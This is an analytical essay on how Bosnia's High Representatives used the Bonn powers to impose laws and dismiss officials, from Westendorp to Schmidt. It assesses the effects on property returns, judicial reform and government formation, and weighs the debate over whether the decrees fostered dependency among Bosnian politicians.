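Franić starts Ashdown's term in March 2002, two months early, so some of the decisions counted as Ashdown's may be Petritsch's. Even allowing for this, Knaus and Martin's claim that Petritsch tripled Westendorp's monthly rate looks too high. OHR's list of decisions has no entries from August 2014 to July 2021. Schmidt then revived the powers, and Hadzovic (2026), in *Odlazak Nijemca koji je trajno promijenio BiH*, calls this their most intensive use in about fifteen years. Vukić (2026), in *Kristijan Šmit završio mandat, donosimo pregled svih njegovih odluka*, counts 25 decisions by Schmidt, though three of the entries on OHR's list are a correction and two notices. That total is still modest, since Ashdown averaged 25 decisions in less than three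 months.

Szewczyk's breakdown by type, using the OHR's own categories, covers the years up to 2009.

| Type | Decisions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Removals and suspensions | 183 | 22 officials dismissed on one day in November 1999 |
| Judicial reform | 182 | reappointment of judges |
| Property, return and reconciliation | 119 | cemetery for the victims of Srebrenica |
| State symbols, state institutions and the constitution | 111 | flag, border police |
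| People indicted for war crimes | 111 | dismissal of officials accused of helping suspects |
| Economy | 95 | bank notes, laws on weights and measures |
| The Federation, Mostar and its canton | 76 | Mostar airport |
| Media | 18 | broadcasting regulator |

Counting decisions gives a state court the same weight as the design of a canton's seal. Franić complains that 60 per cent of imposed decisions strengthened the Entities and only 40 per cent built the state. But the calculation covers only three of the eight categories, and the 60 per cent includes appointments of foreign judges and prosecutors, which did little to strengthen the Entities. Franić rightly criticises the planning, however. The Peace Implementation Council set clear goals only in 2000, and the OHR had no plan for completing its mission until 2002, by which time High Representatives had already imposed more than 260 decisions.

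### Symbols, number plates and citizenship

Parliament passed two of the three laws that the Bonn conference had demanded, one of them a day late, and Westendorp had to impose the third, an interim law on citizenship (OHR, *Decision imposing the Law on Citizenship of BiH*, 1997). Parliament did replace the interim law, but took nineteen months. Both chambers adopted their own citizenship law on 27 July 1999 (Parliamentary Assembly of Bosnia and Herzegovina, *Law on Citizenship of Bosnia and Herzegovina*, 1999).

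On 27 March 1998 Westendorp imposed the design of the new bank notes, a day after the governor of the central bank, Peter Nicholl, recommended removing the word "coupon" from them. OHR's *HR's Decisions* records that in May Westendorp imposed a coat of arms and set deadlines for common number plates. Until then a car's plates had shown which side its driver came from, and many people were afraid to drive into the other Entity. The new plates used only letters that look the same in the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets and had no town code. Traffic between the Entities soon grew.

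Szewczyk doubts that flags and bank notes had much to do with keeping the peace or protecting human rights, and objects that the early decisions came with almost no reasons. The first criticism applies more to the flag than to the number plates, which restored some freedom of movement. But all these decisions had a practical advantage. Once most drivers have the new plates and most shops take the new money, nobody gains much by holding out, and the rivals don't need to keep cooperating. The national anthem, which Westendorp imposed in June 1999, is a partial exception, because it has a tune but parliament still hadn't agreed on lyrics more than twenty years later.

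### Getting homes back

The property laws had a much larger effect on people's lives, and they needed far more enforcement. During the war, local authorities reassigned the homes of people who had fled, often to displaced families from their own side. Many were socially owned flats, which families didn't own but had a lasting right to live in under Yugoslav law. Wartime laws cancelled that right. Both Entities repealed these laws in 1998 under foreign pressure, but the replacements set short deadlines for claims and left officials many ways to delay. In April 1999 Westendorp extended the deadline for claiming flats in the Federation by three months, as OHR's list shows.

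In October 1999 Petritsch imposed amendments that gave the two Entities nearly the same rules. The obstruction continued, and he kept issuing decisions. In November he annulled a winter ban on evictions that the Republika Srpska assembly had declared, and in December he extended that Entity's deadline for claims to flats. On 7 September 2000 he dismissed fifteen officials, including the heads of eight local housing offices. International agencies also monitored the housing offices town by town and published how many claims each had settled.

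Claimants had recovered their homes in about a fifth of cases by the end of 2000, and in more than nine out of ten, or roughly 200,000 homes, by the end of 2003. Minority returns, in which people went back to places where another group was now dominant, also increased. The UN refugee agency recorded about 41,000 in 1999, 67,000 in 2000, 92,000 in 2001 and 102,000 in 2002. By the end of 2004 there had been around 450,000 minority returns since the war.

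The property laws gave hundreds of thousands of people the right to reclaim their homes, but they did not restore Bosnia's pre-war mix of population. Many owners sold or exchanged their homes instead of moving back, because they had jobs elsewhere, their children had settled in new schools, or they did not trust their old neighbours.

Dismissals alone achieved less. Westendorp removed the Croat mayor of Stolac in March 1998 for obstructing the return of Bosniaks. The mayor resigned immediately and his party chose a replacement the next day, which Szewczyk takes as a sign that the decision was legitimate. But in November 1999 Petritsch removed a later mayor of Stolac too. Although everyone had complied with the first dismissal, the party that ran the town could still choose the next mayor. The housing campaign was better designed because it required officials to produce results that outsiders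 could count.

### Making judges reapply

The OHR first tried to clean up the courts case by case. From 2000, citizens could complain about corrupt or biased judges and prosecutors. Local bodies investigated the complaints under the supervision of the Independent Judicial Commission, an international body with 64 staff. Knaus and Martin report that 572 complaints in the Federation in 2002 led to 70 investigations, while Republika Srpska had about six complaints in the first eighteen months. Nationwide, six judges and prosecutors lost their jobs.

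The Office of the High Representative (OHR) concluded that the earlier review of judges and prosecutors had failed. In 2002 it decreed that all of them had to resign and reapply, including judges who had passed the review and been promised life tenure. This shifted the burden of proof to the applicants, who now had to show that they were fit for office. The Council of Europe objected that this amounted to disciplinary action without the usual safeguards. In May 2002, while the new scheme was being prepared, the OHR simultaneously suspended ten judges, a prosecutor and a deputy justice minister. After that, according to Knaus and Martin, hardly anyone in the judiciary dared to protest.

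Knaus and Martin ran the European Stability Initiative, a think tank that campaigned against the Bonn powers, and wrote before the process had finished. Their numbers don't show who was right, because six dismissals could mean that most judges were honest, or that people were afraid to complain or saw no point in it. The commission had little evidence either way, which was a weak basis for putting every judge's job at risk.

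New judicial councils with foreign members completed the reappointments in 2004. That year the Entities also agreed to a single state council to appoint and discipline judges. Bosnia got the new system quickly and it has lasted, but in 2019 experts advising the European Commission described allegations of politicisation and conflicts of interest in the council, and said that it had failed to carry out reforms. A decree could replace judges and the body that chose them, but the new body still had to resist the political pressure that its predecessors had faced.

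### Reforms that parliament voted for

Ashdown got two of the largest reforms through parliament. After the war, Bosnia's Entities had separate armies with no effective joint command. In 2002 investigators found that the Republika Srpska aircraft company Orao had been helping Iraq's air force in breach of a UN embargo. The scandal weakened Republika Srpska's case for keeping control of its army, and Ashdown set up a commission of local and foreign members under an American chairman. NATO offered Bosnia a place in Partnership for Peace, its programme for countries outside the alliance, if it put its forces under one command. Parliament created a state defence ministry and a joint command in 2003, and in 2005 it voted to merge the two armies from the start of 2006.

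Indirect tax reform followed a similar path. Each Entity had collected its own customs duties and sales tax, which made it easy to avoid tax by moving goods between the Entities on paper. A commission under a European chairman drafted a law for a single tax authority, and parliament passed it in December 2003. A value-added tax of 17 per cent started in January 2006. The Entities still argue over how to share the revenue, but the state now has a reliable source of money.

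"Agreed" needs some qualification, because Ashdown created both commissions by decree. Franić describes the usual procedure in these years: a local commission appointed by the High Representative drafted a law, and if parliament didn't pass it, the High Representative imposed it. In Franić's view, this only made it look as if Bosnians were deciding. That view is too harsh for defence and tax, because Ashdown accepted that he could not impose a transfer of powers from the Entities to the state. Republika Srpska's leaders would have faced serious consequences for refusing, but the transfer needed their consent and they gave it.

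Republika Srpska's leaders refused to give up their police force. Ashdown appointed a commission on police reform in 2004, and the European Union made three principles a condition for its first major agreement with Bosnia. The state would control police budgets and laws, politicians would stop interfering in police work, and police districts would be drawn according to practical needs, even if they crossed the boundary between the Entities. The last principle meant that Republika Srpska would lose its own police, which its leaders valued more than an army they could barely afford and had no prospect of using. After almost four years of talks, parliament passed two laws in April 2008 that created coordinating bodies at state level but left the Entities' police forces in place. The EU accepted this and signed the agreement in June.

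Police reform failed even though the High Representative's office and the parliament were the same as in the earlier reforms and the European reward on offer was larger. This is evidence against the idea that the prospect of EU membership was the main reason the earlier reforms succeeded. It also shows how much a reform's success depended on what the Entities had to give up.

In October 2007, while the police talks were stalled, Lajčák tried imposing a rule to make the Council of Ministers harder to block. Under the old rule, a decision needed the votes of at least two ministers from each constituent people, and he reduced this to one. Republika Srpska's leaders rejected the change, and Lajčák had to issue an interpretation of his decision to calm the dispute. According to Franić, he came to see the Bonn powers as a "dead horse".

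### Forming a government in the Federation

Schmidt's most disputed decisions concerned the Federation, where Bosniak and Croat parties have to form a government together. After the 2018 election they failed to do so, and the previous government stayed in office for the entire four-year term. Inzko had tried to help after the 2010 election by suspending election commission rulings on the Federation's new authorities, but a year of political crisis followed, perhaps the worst in a decade by Franić's account.

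On 2 October 2022, shortly after the polls closed in a general election, Schmidt imposed changes to the election law and the Federation's constitution. They enlarged the Federation's upper house from 58 to 80 members, changed how parliament chose the Federation's president and vice-presidents, and added measures to prevent long delays in forming a government. Hadzovic quotes supporters who argue that without these changes the Federation could have stayed deadlocked for years. Critics argue that Schmidt strengthened the ethnic principle in politics and gave the main Croat party, the HDZ, much of what it wanted.

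Schmidt announced the changes on election day, after people had voted, which made matters worse. He argued that announcing them earlier would have interfered with the campaign, and that they did not affect how anyone's ballot was counted. But voters had just elected the ten cantonal assemblies that choose the Federation's upper house, without knowing how many upper-house seats those assemblies would fill or what a group would need to nominate a president. Applying the changes from the next election would have avoided this problem, but it would have risked another four years without a government.

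The changes did not prevent a new deadlock. By April 2023 a coalition had a majority in the Federation's lower house, but the constitution required both vice-presidents to agree to the new government. The Bosniak vice-president, whose party the coalition had left out, refused. On 27 April Schmidt suspended the relevant part of the constitution for a day, and the lower house confirmed the government on 28 April.

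The case for the High Representative's decision to remove the veto is fairly simple. Nearly seven months after the election, a majority was ready to govern and one person was blocking it. But the constitution gave that person a veto on purpose, and a High Representative who removes it just when a particular coalition needs it gone is choosing between parties, whatever the intention. The Federation did get a new government in seven months, after failing to get one at all in the previous term, and it would be hard to attribute that to troops, aid or the EU.

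Schmidt also imposed decisions about money. In June 2022 he imposed funding for the general election after Bosnia's authorities failed to provide it. In July 2025 he amended the law on financing state institutions, partly to pay for new voting technology. Seven months later he had to issue OHR's *Authentic Interpretation of the Decision Enacting the Law on Amendments* (2026) to explain how to apply the amendment. The election commission received the money from the central bank's profits only after that, according to EUpravo zato's *CEC receives funds from the Central Bank of Bosnia and Herzegovina*.

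### What the office can take credit for

While High Representatives were imposing decisions, Bosnia also had foreign troops, aid and the hope of joining the EU, so good results after a decision do not prove that the decision caused them. Minority returns, for example, rose after the property laws of October 1999, but Croatia's president Franjo Tuđman died that December and Serbia's Slobodan Milošević fell from power in October 2000. Both had backed nationalist parties in Bosnia. Donors were also rebuilding houses, and peacekeepers made it safer to go home.

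The recovery of homes is easier to credit to the office. A family needed a legal right to its home, an official who confirmed that right, and usually the departure of the people living there. Aid could pay for a new roof but couldn't supply any of these. The imposed laws supplied the right, and dismissals put pressure on officials to confirm it. The police who carried out evictions and the foreign agencies watching them also mattered, but it is difficult to see how nearly all claimants could have succeeded under the laws of 1998.

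The evidence that the Bonn powers helped prevent another war is weaker. Szewczyk argues that the imposed decisions relieved political deadlock that might otherwise have brought down the Dayton settlement. But Bosnia stayed at peace for two years before anyone imposed a law, with tens of thousands of NATO-led soldiers in the country. It also stayed at peace from 2014 to 2021, when High Representatives imposed nothing. By then, the EU force that took over from NATO had already shrunk, from 6,300 soldiers in December 2004 to 2,000 by September 2009.

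Troops probably did most to prevent fighting in the early years, while imposed decisions may have helped by making travel safer and removing some of the officials who encouraged violence. By the 2010s, peace no longer depended on regular imposed decisions. Politicians knew the High Representative might still use the powers, which may have deterred them, but they also knew the soldiers could call for reinforcements, and nobody has a way to separate the two effects. The situation in 1997 may also have been more dangerous than it looks in hindsight, which would strengthen the case for the powers.

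Bosnia's institutions have not become similarly independent. OHR's *69th Report of the High Representative for Implementation of the Peace Agreement* (2026) calls the security situation "stable but fragile" and describes disputes as confined to politics. In the months before the report, foreign governments deliberately left more decisions to Bosnian leaders, but OHR says they stuck to their entrenched positions. OHR has an interest in showing that it is still needed, but the repeated struggles over budgets and governments support its description.

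Former High Representatives draw different conclusions from this record. In an interview before he left office, published in Tageblatt as *Das Land braucht weiterhin eine Art Schiedsrichter* (2026), Schmidt argued that Bosnia still needs a kind of referee. Ferstl (2026) reported in *Bosnien bald ohne Schiedsrichter?* that Petritsch, who imposed the property laws, was by then among the critics questioning whether the post should exist.

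## Did imposed decisions weaken Bosnian politicians' own responsibility?

Petritsch had doubts about the Bonn powers even while he was using them. In January 2000 four Sarajevo intellectuals wrote in the weekly *Dani* that Bosnia's politicians were obstructing their own state. They asked him to suspend its parliaments and presidency and run the country as a protectorate for a year. Petritsch refused. He replied that people would learn to run their country only if they had the chance, and that even his limited powers had led to "a certain culture of dependency". But he said he would keep imposing necessary laws whenever parliament failed to pass them.

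The dispute is about domestic ownership, meaning the parties' readiness to make, defend and carry out decisions themselves. The anthropologist Andrew Gilbert, who studied the office's press releases, speeches and open letters, thinks this two-sided answer was typical of Petritsch and useful to him. Petritsch had to get results, often by decree, while also showing that Bosnians were learning to govern themselves, and decrees made that harder to believe. So he called his powers an exception for exceptional times, and spoke sometimes as the delegate of foreign governments and sometimes as the defender of ordinary Bosnians. This left him free to act or hold back in each case, but his decrees in the public's name also encouraged people to ask for more of them.

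Petritsch did try to avoid imposing one large reform. In 2000 the Constitutional Court ruled that Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs must have equal standing in both Entities, so the Entities had to amend their constitutions. Petritsch wanted local leaders to agree on the amendments themselves, to show that domestic ownership worked. After months of negotiation, he imposed amendments a few weeks before he left office.

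### The dependency argument

Knaus and Martin accepted that foreign officials needed some coercive powers in the early years, when paramilitary groups were terrorising parts of the country, but they objected to how the powers were used later. Nobody had defined when the emergency would end, so its meaning kept changing. Officials first justified the powers by the lack of basic institutions, then by the strength of the nationalist parties, and then by crime and corruption, until by 2003 they could treat a badly run tax office as an emergency.

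As the justification widened, the office also began to set the political agenda. In December 2002 Ashdown told the newly elected House of Representatives to start work on "Justice and Jobs", a programme of ten pledges and 69 specific commitments. The members' first task was to carry out a programme that his staff had written and no voter had chosen.

Politicians have less reason to bargain with rivals or defend an unpopular bill when a foreign official will impose the law anyway and they can blame him for it. The public may also get used to this arrangement. Knaus and Martin quote a newspaper commentator who wished in November 2000 that Petritsch could have won the election, because he needed no coalition or consensus to work for the general good.

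The political scientist David Chandler had already made a similar but broader argument in *Bosnia: Faking Democracy after Dayton* (1999). In his account, outsiders take over policy because local institutions look too divided to make it. When those institutions have little to decide, politicians have nothing to bargain over and voters have no way to judge them. People then go on relying on their own ethnic group and on the parties that claim to protect it. The outsiders see nationalist parties winning elections and conclude that they have to stay.

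Chandler distrusted the whole project of teaching democracy from outside, while Knaus and Martin mainly wanted limits on it. Their model was the Roman dictator, who had a defined task and at most six months to complete it. They proposed a similar rule for Bosnia, with emergency conditions that anyone could verify and that a body independent of the High Representative would check. A separate commission, ideally with elected members, would review every dismissal and imposed law. Knaus continued the argument four years later in *The worst in class* (Bender and Knaus 2007), which blamed the protectorate for harming Bosnia's European future.

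Most of this evidence is about the office rather than the politicians. It shows fairly clearly that High Representatives used their powers more often and for less urgent reasons. It doesn't show that this made Bosnian leaders less responsible, because they had agreed on very little in 1996 and 1997, before anyone could impose a law. To show dependency, critics need cases in which leaders could have decided something themselves but chose to leave it to the High Representative.

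### The Alliance for Change

Their best case is what followed the general election of 11 November 2000. The election allowed the Alliance for Change, a coalition of parties that did not campaign for a single ethnic group, to replace the nationalists in government. Foreign officials had worked for this result. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe paid for posters urging people to vote for change. The American diplomat Richard Holbrooke announced on a visit that the United States would suspend aid to Republika Srpska unless the Serb Democratic Party stayed out of government.

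According to Knaus and Martin, the OHR imposed ten laws the day after the election, on subjects ranging from the courts to weights and measures. It also gave incoming officials a list of further bills to pass within a hundred days. Some people had expected the decrees to stop, because High Representatives had defended imposing laws by saying that nationalist parties were blocking them.

Key members of the Alliance then told the OHR that they would form a government only if it took charge of some of the most controversial social and economic policies. The Party for Bosnia and Herzegovina, led by Haris Silajdžić, wrote that it would join only if the OHR agreed to penalise any person or institution that obstructed change. On 30 November the deputy head of the OHR's political department complained in an email that foreign embassies already wanted to use the High Representative's powers "for their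 games", and that local parties were now trying to use the office against their opponents.

Silajdžić's condition has an innocent explanation. Officials loyal to the old parties still held posts throughout the state, and a new government might reasonably want help against them. Asking an outsider to punish obstruction is different from asking them to govern. The demand about controversial policies is much harder to excuse, because these parties were about to take power with strong foreign support and wanted somebody else to sign the unpopular laws.

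The order of events also supports the critics. The OHR imposed its ten laws before a coalition had formed that could ask for them, so the parties had just seen that decrees would continue whoever won. Still, Knaus and Martin were campaigning against the High Representative's powers when they gave this account, and the only evidence for the parties' motives is one internal email and one party's written terms.

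In October 2001 Zlatko Lagumdžija, who chaired the Council of Ministers in the Alliance government, protested that people held his government responsible when international organisations failed to get results. He asked for clear criteria for deciding when Bosnia no longer needed such close supervision. Nobody acted on the request, and the nationalist parties won the election a year later.

### When it pays to wait for a decree

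An example with invented numbers shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a party leader values a law at 4 but would lose 3 in support by voting for it as part of a compromise, because some voters dislike any deal with rival parties. The compromise is worth 4 − 3 = 1 to the leader and deadlock is worth 0, so the leader compromises.

Now suppose that an outsider may impose the same law if the parties fail to agree. A leader who refuses to compromise loses no support among voters and still gets the law if the outsider acts. If the probability of that is *p*, refusing is worth 4*p*. The leader compromises only if 4*p* is at most 1, so *p* can be at most 0.25.

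| Probability of imposition | Value of refusing | Value of compromising | Leader's choice | Chance that the law takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Compromise | 100% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | Compromise (a tie) | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | Refuse | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | Refuse | 100% |

An outsider who steps in half the time gets fewer laws enacted than one who never does. Stepping in every time gets all the laws enacted, but no leader has defended any of them in public.

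The result changes if the voters' penalty for compromising is 5 instead of 3. Compromising is then worth −1, so the leader refuses even without an outsider. Imposing the law therefore doesn't displace a bargain that politicians would otherwise have reached.

Critics of the Bonn powers think the political penalty for passing many of the blocked laws was about 3, low enough that leaders would have struck bargains without the decrees. Defenders think the penalty was usually closer to 5. Weights and measures support the critics, since it is hard to believe that any voter would have punished a politician over them. The politicians who abstained on the flag also seem to have expected a decree, since Westendorp had already promised one. The housing laws support the defenders, because the families who had to move out were often supporters of the local officials in charge of evicting them.

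The High Representative could not directly observe how much a leader would lose politically by compromising, and leaders had every reason to exaggerate that loss. Leaders who have to persuade voters to accept compromises may also gradually reduce the loss from 5 to 3, which won't happen if they never have to try. This is probably the best version of the dependency argument, because under it an imposed law may have been necessary at the time and still have made the next agreement harder.

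### The case for the powers

Ashdown addressed this concern in his speech to parliament in December 2002. He said the choice was not whether to reform but how fast, and "who will drive the process of reform—you or me?" He offered to compromise if parliament proposed workable ideas, and added, "The more you reform, the less I will have to." He thought Bosnia could not wait for better habits to develop because the economic support it had depended on for years was being withdrawn.

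The example assumed that the outsider would impose exactly the law the leader wanted, but Ashdown could impose something less welcome or dismiss people who resisted. If the imposed law is worth only 1 to the leader, refusing is never worth more than 1, and compromising is at least as good however likely a decree is. A penalty of 3 for refusing has the same effect. So a threat to impose can produce agreement if politicians expect the decree to be worse than their own bargain. The defence and tax reforms, which parliament passed under heavy pressure, fit this quite well.

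But Ashdown issued more decisions than any other High Representative, so the offer did not make decrees rare. Domestic ownership also requires politicians to do more than vote for a reform that foreigners have designed. They have to carry it out and defend it after the pressure has gone.

Szewczyk defended the powers on different grounds, concluding in 2010 that High Representatives had generally used them legitimately, though he criticised particular decisions and some whole categories of decisions. He considered a decision legitimate if it served the common interests of those with real influence, through a process they had authorised. He wanted to keep the powers but restrict them to preserving peace, promoting the democratic process and protecting human rights, with a formal hearing before each decision.

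This doesn't answer the dependency argument, because a decision can be legitimate in this sense and still lead politicians to wait for the next one. Szewczyk's remarks on recent history are more relevant. From 2006 the European Union planned to close the OHR, assuming that the prospect of membership would bring Bosnian leaders together. By 2010 he thought events had disproved this.

### Did leaders agree more once decrees became rare?

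If imposed decisions were displacing local agreements, agreements should have become more common after 2006, when the High Representative began imposing far fewer decisions, and especially from 2014 to 2021, when he imposed none.

Parliament had some successes. In 2009 it amended the constitution for the first time, to protect the status of Brčko, a small self-governing district in the north-east. In 2012 it passed a law for the first census since the war. But larger efforts failed. In April 2006 a package of constitutional reforms that the main parties had negotiated fell two votes short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the House of Representatives. Talks sponsored by the EU and the United States at the Butmir military base collapsed in 2009. Later that year the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Bosnia could not bar people outside the three constituent peoples from running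 for the presidency, and parliament had still not changed the rule when the country voted in 2022.

The time that parties took to form a state government after each election is a rough measure of their ability to agree.

| Election | Approximate months to a new Council of Ministers | Use of the Bonn powers |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 3 | Frequent |
| 2006 | 4 | Declining |
| 2010 | 16 | Rare |
| 2014 | 6 | None |
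| 2018 | 14 | None |
| 2022 | 4 | Revived |

The two longest delays came when decrees were rare or absent. Six elections are far too few to show that decrees speed up coalition talks, and each delay had its own causes. But the table does not support the prediction that leaders would agree more readily once they had to manage alone.

The recent evidence does not either. Crishock, the acting High Representative, reported to the United Nations on the period from mid-April to mid-October 2026. According to Federalna's summary, *Izvješće visokog predstavnika UN-u* (2026), obstruction in the Council of Ministers and parliament had limited lawmaking and delayed appointments and funding. In *Lobiranje nije promijenilo izvještaj OHR-a*, Madžarević (2026) describes sessions that could pass no laws because too few members turned up. The government of Republika Srpska complained in a letter to the UN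 that the Constitutional Court had only seven of its nine judges, but Madžarević points out that the Entity's own authorities had refused to fill the vacancies.

Several other things changed around 2006, which makes this a poor test. Milorad Dodik became prime minister of Republika Srpska that year and increasingly campaigned against the central state, while Silajdžić won a seat in the presidency on a promise to abolish the Entities. Foreign troops were leaving, and the governments backing the High Representative were less united. The easier reforms had already been made, leaving the harder disputes. Any of these changes could have reduced agreement even if ending regular decrees was helping.

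High Representatives also kept the power to issue decrees, so a leader who refused to compromise in 2015 could still hope that one of them would use it later. That hope was reasonable, since Schmidt used the power repeatedly after 2021. And if years of decrees had taught politicians to wait, they would not lose the habit in the first year without one. A defender of the dependency argument can therefore explain away almost any result, which makes the argument less informative.

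The evidence counts against the simple claim that Bosnian leaders would have settled their main disputes if outsiders had stepped back. They did not do so in fifteen years with few or no decrees. They seem to have had too much to lose by compromising on the structure of the state, with or without a High Representative. Dependency probably did more harm in ordinary legislation, where leaders had less to lose and a government could have taken the blame for an unpopular law.

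Voters may have lost interest too. Turnout in the general election on 4 October 2026 was 42 per cent, down from just over 50 per cent in 2022, according to Federalna. This would fit Chandler's view that elections matter less when elected politicians decide little. But many registered voters live abroad, and people have other reasons to stay at home.

### The conditions for closing the office

The Steering Board could have tested the argument properly by closing the OHR. It first planned to do so in 2007 and then in 2008. In February 2008 it replaced the date with a list known as "5+2", five objectives and two conditions. Bosnia's authorities have to:

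- settle how the state and other levels of government divide public property;
- settle the ownership of military property;
- carry out the international arbitration award on Brčko, which both Entities had claimed;
- put public finances on a sustainable footing;
- entrench the rule of law.

One of the two conditions was that Bosnia sign an association agreement with the EU, which it did in June 2008. The other is that the Steering Board judge Bosnia to be in full compliance with the Dayton Agreement.

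Setting conditions for the OHR's closure instead of a date was meant to stop the office from leaving too early. But one of those conditions, dividing public property, requires a law, and Bosnia's vetoes apply to it. A party that can block that law can therefore keep the OHR open.

The government of Republika Srpska says that its rivals are doing this. In a letter to the UN, which the Entity's public broadcaster, РТРС, covered in *Влада Српске*, it argued that Bosniak parties regard the OHR as a powerful ally and will never let anyone complete the list. This is a hostile party's guess about its opponents, but Bosniak parties do have an incentive to keep the OHR, because they generally want a stronger state and a High Representative can annul Republika Srpska's laws when they cannot.

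Republika Srpska's leaders have their own reason to hold out. They want the OHR gone, but they also claim much of the disputed property for the Entity and have ignored Constitutional Court rulings on it. If they expect foreign governments to close the office anyway, they have no reason to give up the property first. In its letter, the government rejected the list as having no legal basis, and Škrijelj (2026), in *Uoči sjednice Vijeća sigurnosti UN-a*, reports that it wanted the list permanently dropped. Both sides may therefore delay, one to keep the office open and the other because its leaders hope the office will close without their giving up the property.

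The last condition makes the reward uncertain even for politicians who want to earn it. They could make a painful deal on property and still not satisfy the Steering Board.

Crishock reported in October 2026 that there had been no progress on "5+2" in the previous six months. Public and military property, stable funding for state institutions and laws needed for EU membership were still unresolved. He also warned that Republika Srpska was bypassing state institutions and building its own. Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Izvještaj Ureda visokog predstavnika u BiH* describes these as steps towards gradual de facto separation. The trend in Brčko was generally positive.

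Crishock blamed the blockages on Dodik's party, the SNSD, and on the Croat party HDZ BiH. According to Škrijelj, the SNSD called this a lie, and Dodik said the report proved that the office should close. Borjana Krišto of the HDZ BiH, who chaired the Council of Ministers, said that elected representatives of all three peoples should take responsibility for making decisions, an idea Bosnian politicians rarely object to in principle.

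### A last High Representative

That month Christopher Geidt, a member of Britain's House of Lords who once advised Bildt and Westendorp, proposed a way to end the arrangement. In EUalive's *Bosnia deserves better than permanent probation*, he argued that politicians behave provocatively because the High Representative's powers protect them from the consequences. He didn't excuse them, but he thought three decades of supervision had made responsibility "always someone else's". He also thought a plan for leaving needed a timetable, not just a list of conditions.

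Geidt would keep the OHR for a limited time. The Peace Implementation Council would meet at ministerial level for the first time in nearly twenty years and reduce the High Representative's mandate to a single task, negotiating how Bosnia would work without the OHR. It would appoint somebody with enough authority to do this who was acceptable to both Washington and the Europeans. According to Federalna's *Britanski parlamentarac* (2026), the new High Representative would use the Bonn powers only for that purpose. Klix.ba's *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR* (2026) adds that this would be the last High Representative and would have a clear deadline.

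The same day, Bildt responded that Bosnia deserved better than "the current international and domestic stalemate". Slobodna Bosna's *BOSNA ZASLUŽUJE BOLJE OD SADAŠNJEG HAOSA!* presents this as support for the plan, but in the words it quotes, Bildt endorses only Geidt's view of the problem.

A High Representative limited to a single task could no longer find new reasons to govern, which would address much of what Knaus and Martin objected to. A believable deadline for closing the office would also change the calculation in the example. The probability of a decree is zero once the office has closed, so a leader who wants a law has to bargain for it.

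The deadline is the hardest part to get right. According to Slobodna Bosna, Geidt wants Washington and the Europeans to agree on a time frame, but he also wants Bosnia to meet the existing conditions. If the date arrives and the property dispute is still open, closing the office would reward Republika Srpska's leaders for waiting, while keeping it open would reward any party that wants it to stay. The last High Representative could avoid this choice by imposing a property law shortly before leaving, but Bosnian leaders would expect this and have little reason to agree on their own law first.

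## How far did the High Representative's authority depend on outside support?

Geidt's plan needs both Washington and the Europeans, and so does the office. The office has no soldiers or police, so if officials ignore a law it imposes, somebody else has to make them obey. According to the OHR, in 2026 it had 83 local and 20 international staff and an annual budget of €5,857,618. Foreign governments had failed to pay about €700,000 of that, or 12 per cent, and Russia had paid nothing since February 2022.

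### Soldiers, money and sanctions

In the early years, foreign soldiers could do this when the police would not. There are far fewer of them now.

| Date | Foreign troops under NATO or EU command |
|---|---|
| 1996 | about 60,000 |
| December 2004, when the EU took over from NATO | 6,300 |
| September 2009 | 2,000 |
| January 2022 | about 600 |
| After reinforcement in 2022 | about 1,100 |

The EU sent temporary reinforcements again in March 2025. The OHR's May 2026 report calls a credible force "pivotal" to peace but gives no troop number.

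In 2001 Petritsch needed the larger force to carry out one of his decisions. In March he dismissed Ante Jelavić, the Croat member of the presidency, who had backed a declaration of Croat self-government. He then appointed an administrator to take over Hercegovačka Banka, a Mostar bank suspected of financing the movement. When the administrator's staff and NATO-led troops arrived at its branches on 6 April, crowds attacked them and forced them to withdraw. Twelve days later the troops returned at night with armoured vehicles and seized the bank's records. The administrator had the same legal authority both times, so the second attempt succeeded because of the extra force. Today's force of about a thousand soldiers, spread across the country, could not easily do the same.

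Money also mattered more at the start. Donors promised about $5 billion for reconstruction in the first years after the war, and they could withhold it from towns that kept refugees out. The largest sum on offer now is Bosnia's share of the EU's growth plan for the Western Balkans, worth close to €1 billion. Federalna's *Počelo dvodnevno zasjedanje Upravnog odbora PIC-a* (2026) notes that Bosnia is the only country in the region that has not yet received any of the plan's reform money. The High Representative does not control these payments. From 2002 to 2011 the High Representative also served as the EU's special representative in Bosnia, and so spoke for the organisation that Bosnia hoped to join. The EU then gave that role to a separate official.

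Sanctions became more important as the troops left. In January 2017 the United States froze the assets of Milorad Dodik, the dominant politician in Republika Srpska, and it widened the sanctions in 2022. The sanctions also affected Republika Srpska's finances. The OHR reports that the Entity found it easier to borrow after Washington lifted them in late 2025, a few months before a €300 million bond was due. The EU never adopted similar sanctions against Dodik, because they require unanimity and Hungary opposed them. The strongest penalty for defying the High Representative therefore depended on a single government, which could withdraw it at any time.

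Almost all of this support comes from members of the Steering Board. If they disagree, the High Representative keeps the Bonn powers but cannot be sure that anyone will act when a decision meets resistance.

### Two compromises

Lajčák learned how much his authority depended on outside support in October 2007, after he changed the voting rules of the Council of Ministers. Nikola Špirić, its Serb chairman, resigned on 1 November, and leaders in Republika Srpska threatened to withdraw their representatives from state institutions. Lajčák had the power to dismiss them all, as Ashdown had dismissed sixty officials three years earlier.

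But the circumstances were much less favourable. The EU had cut its force to about 2,500 soldiers that year. Western governments were preparing to recognise Kosovo's independence from Serbia and did not want a second crisis with Serb leaders. Russia sympathised with Republika Srpska. Lajčák agreed to a settlement in which parliament adopted changes he had demanded to its rules, and Republika Srpska's leaders accepted his interpretation of the new rule. On 4 December the EU initialled its association agreement with Bosnia, and Špirić later returned to his post.

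Lajčák's amendment stayed in force, so this was only partly a defeat. He may also have wanted an agreement anyway, because he needed the same leaders' cooperation on police reform. But the leaders who had resisted faced no lasting penalty, and they had turned a binding decision into the start of a negotiation.

The next confrontation began on 13 April 2011, when Republika Srpska's assembly called a referendum on whether voters supported the laws that High Representatives had imposed, especially those creating the state court and prosecutor's office. A "no" vote would not have changed those laws, but it would have given Republika Srpska's leaders a reason to ignore the court. Inzko, then High Representative, called the dispute the most serious crisis since the Dayton Agreement and prepared to annul the assembly's decision. Russia objected, and some European governments preferred to negotiate.

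Catherine Ashton, the EU's foreign policy chief, flew to Banja Luka on 13 May. Dodik agreed to drop the referendum, and in return Ashton offered talks with the EU about Bosnia's judicial system. The assembly then withdrew its decision.

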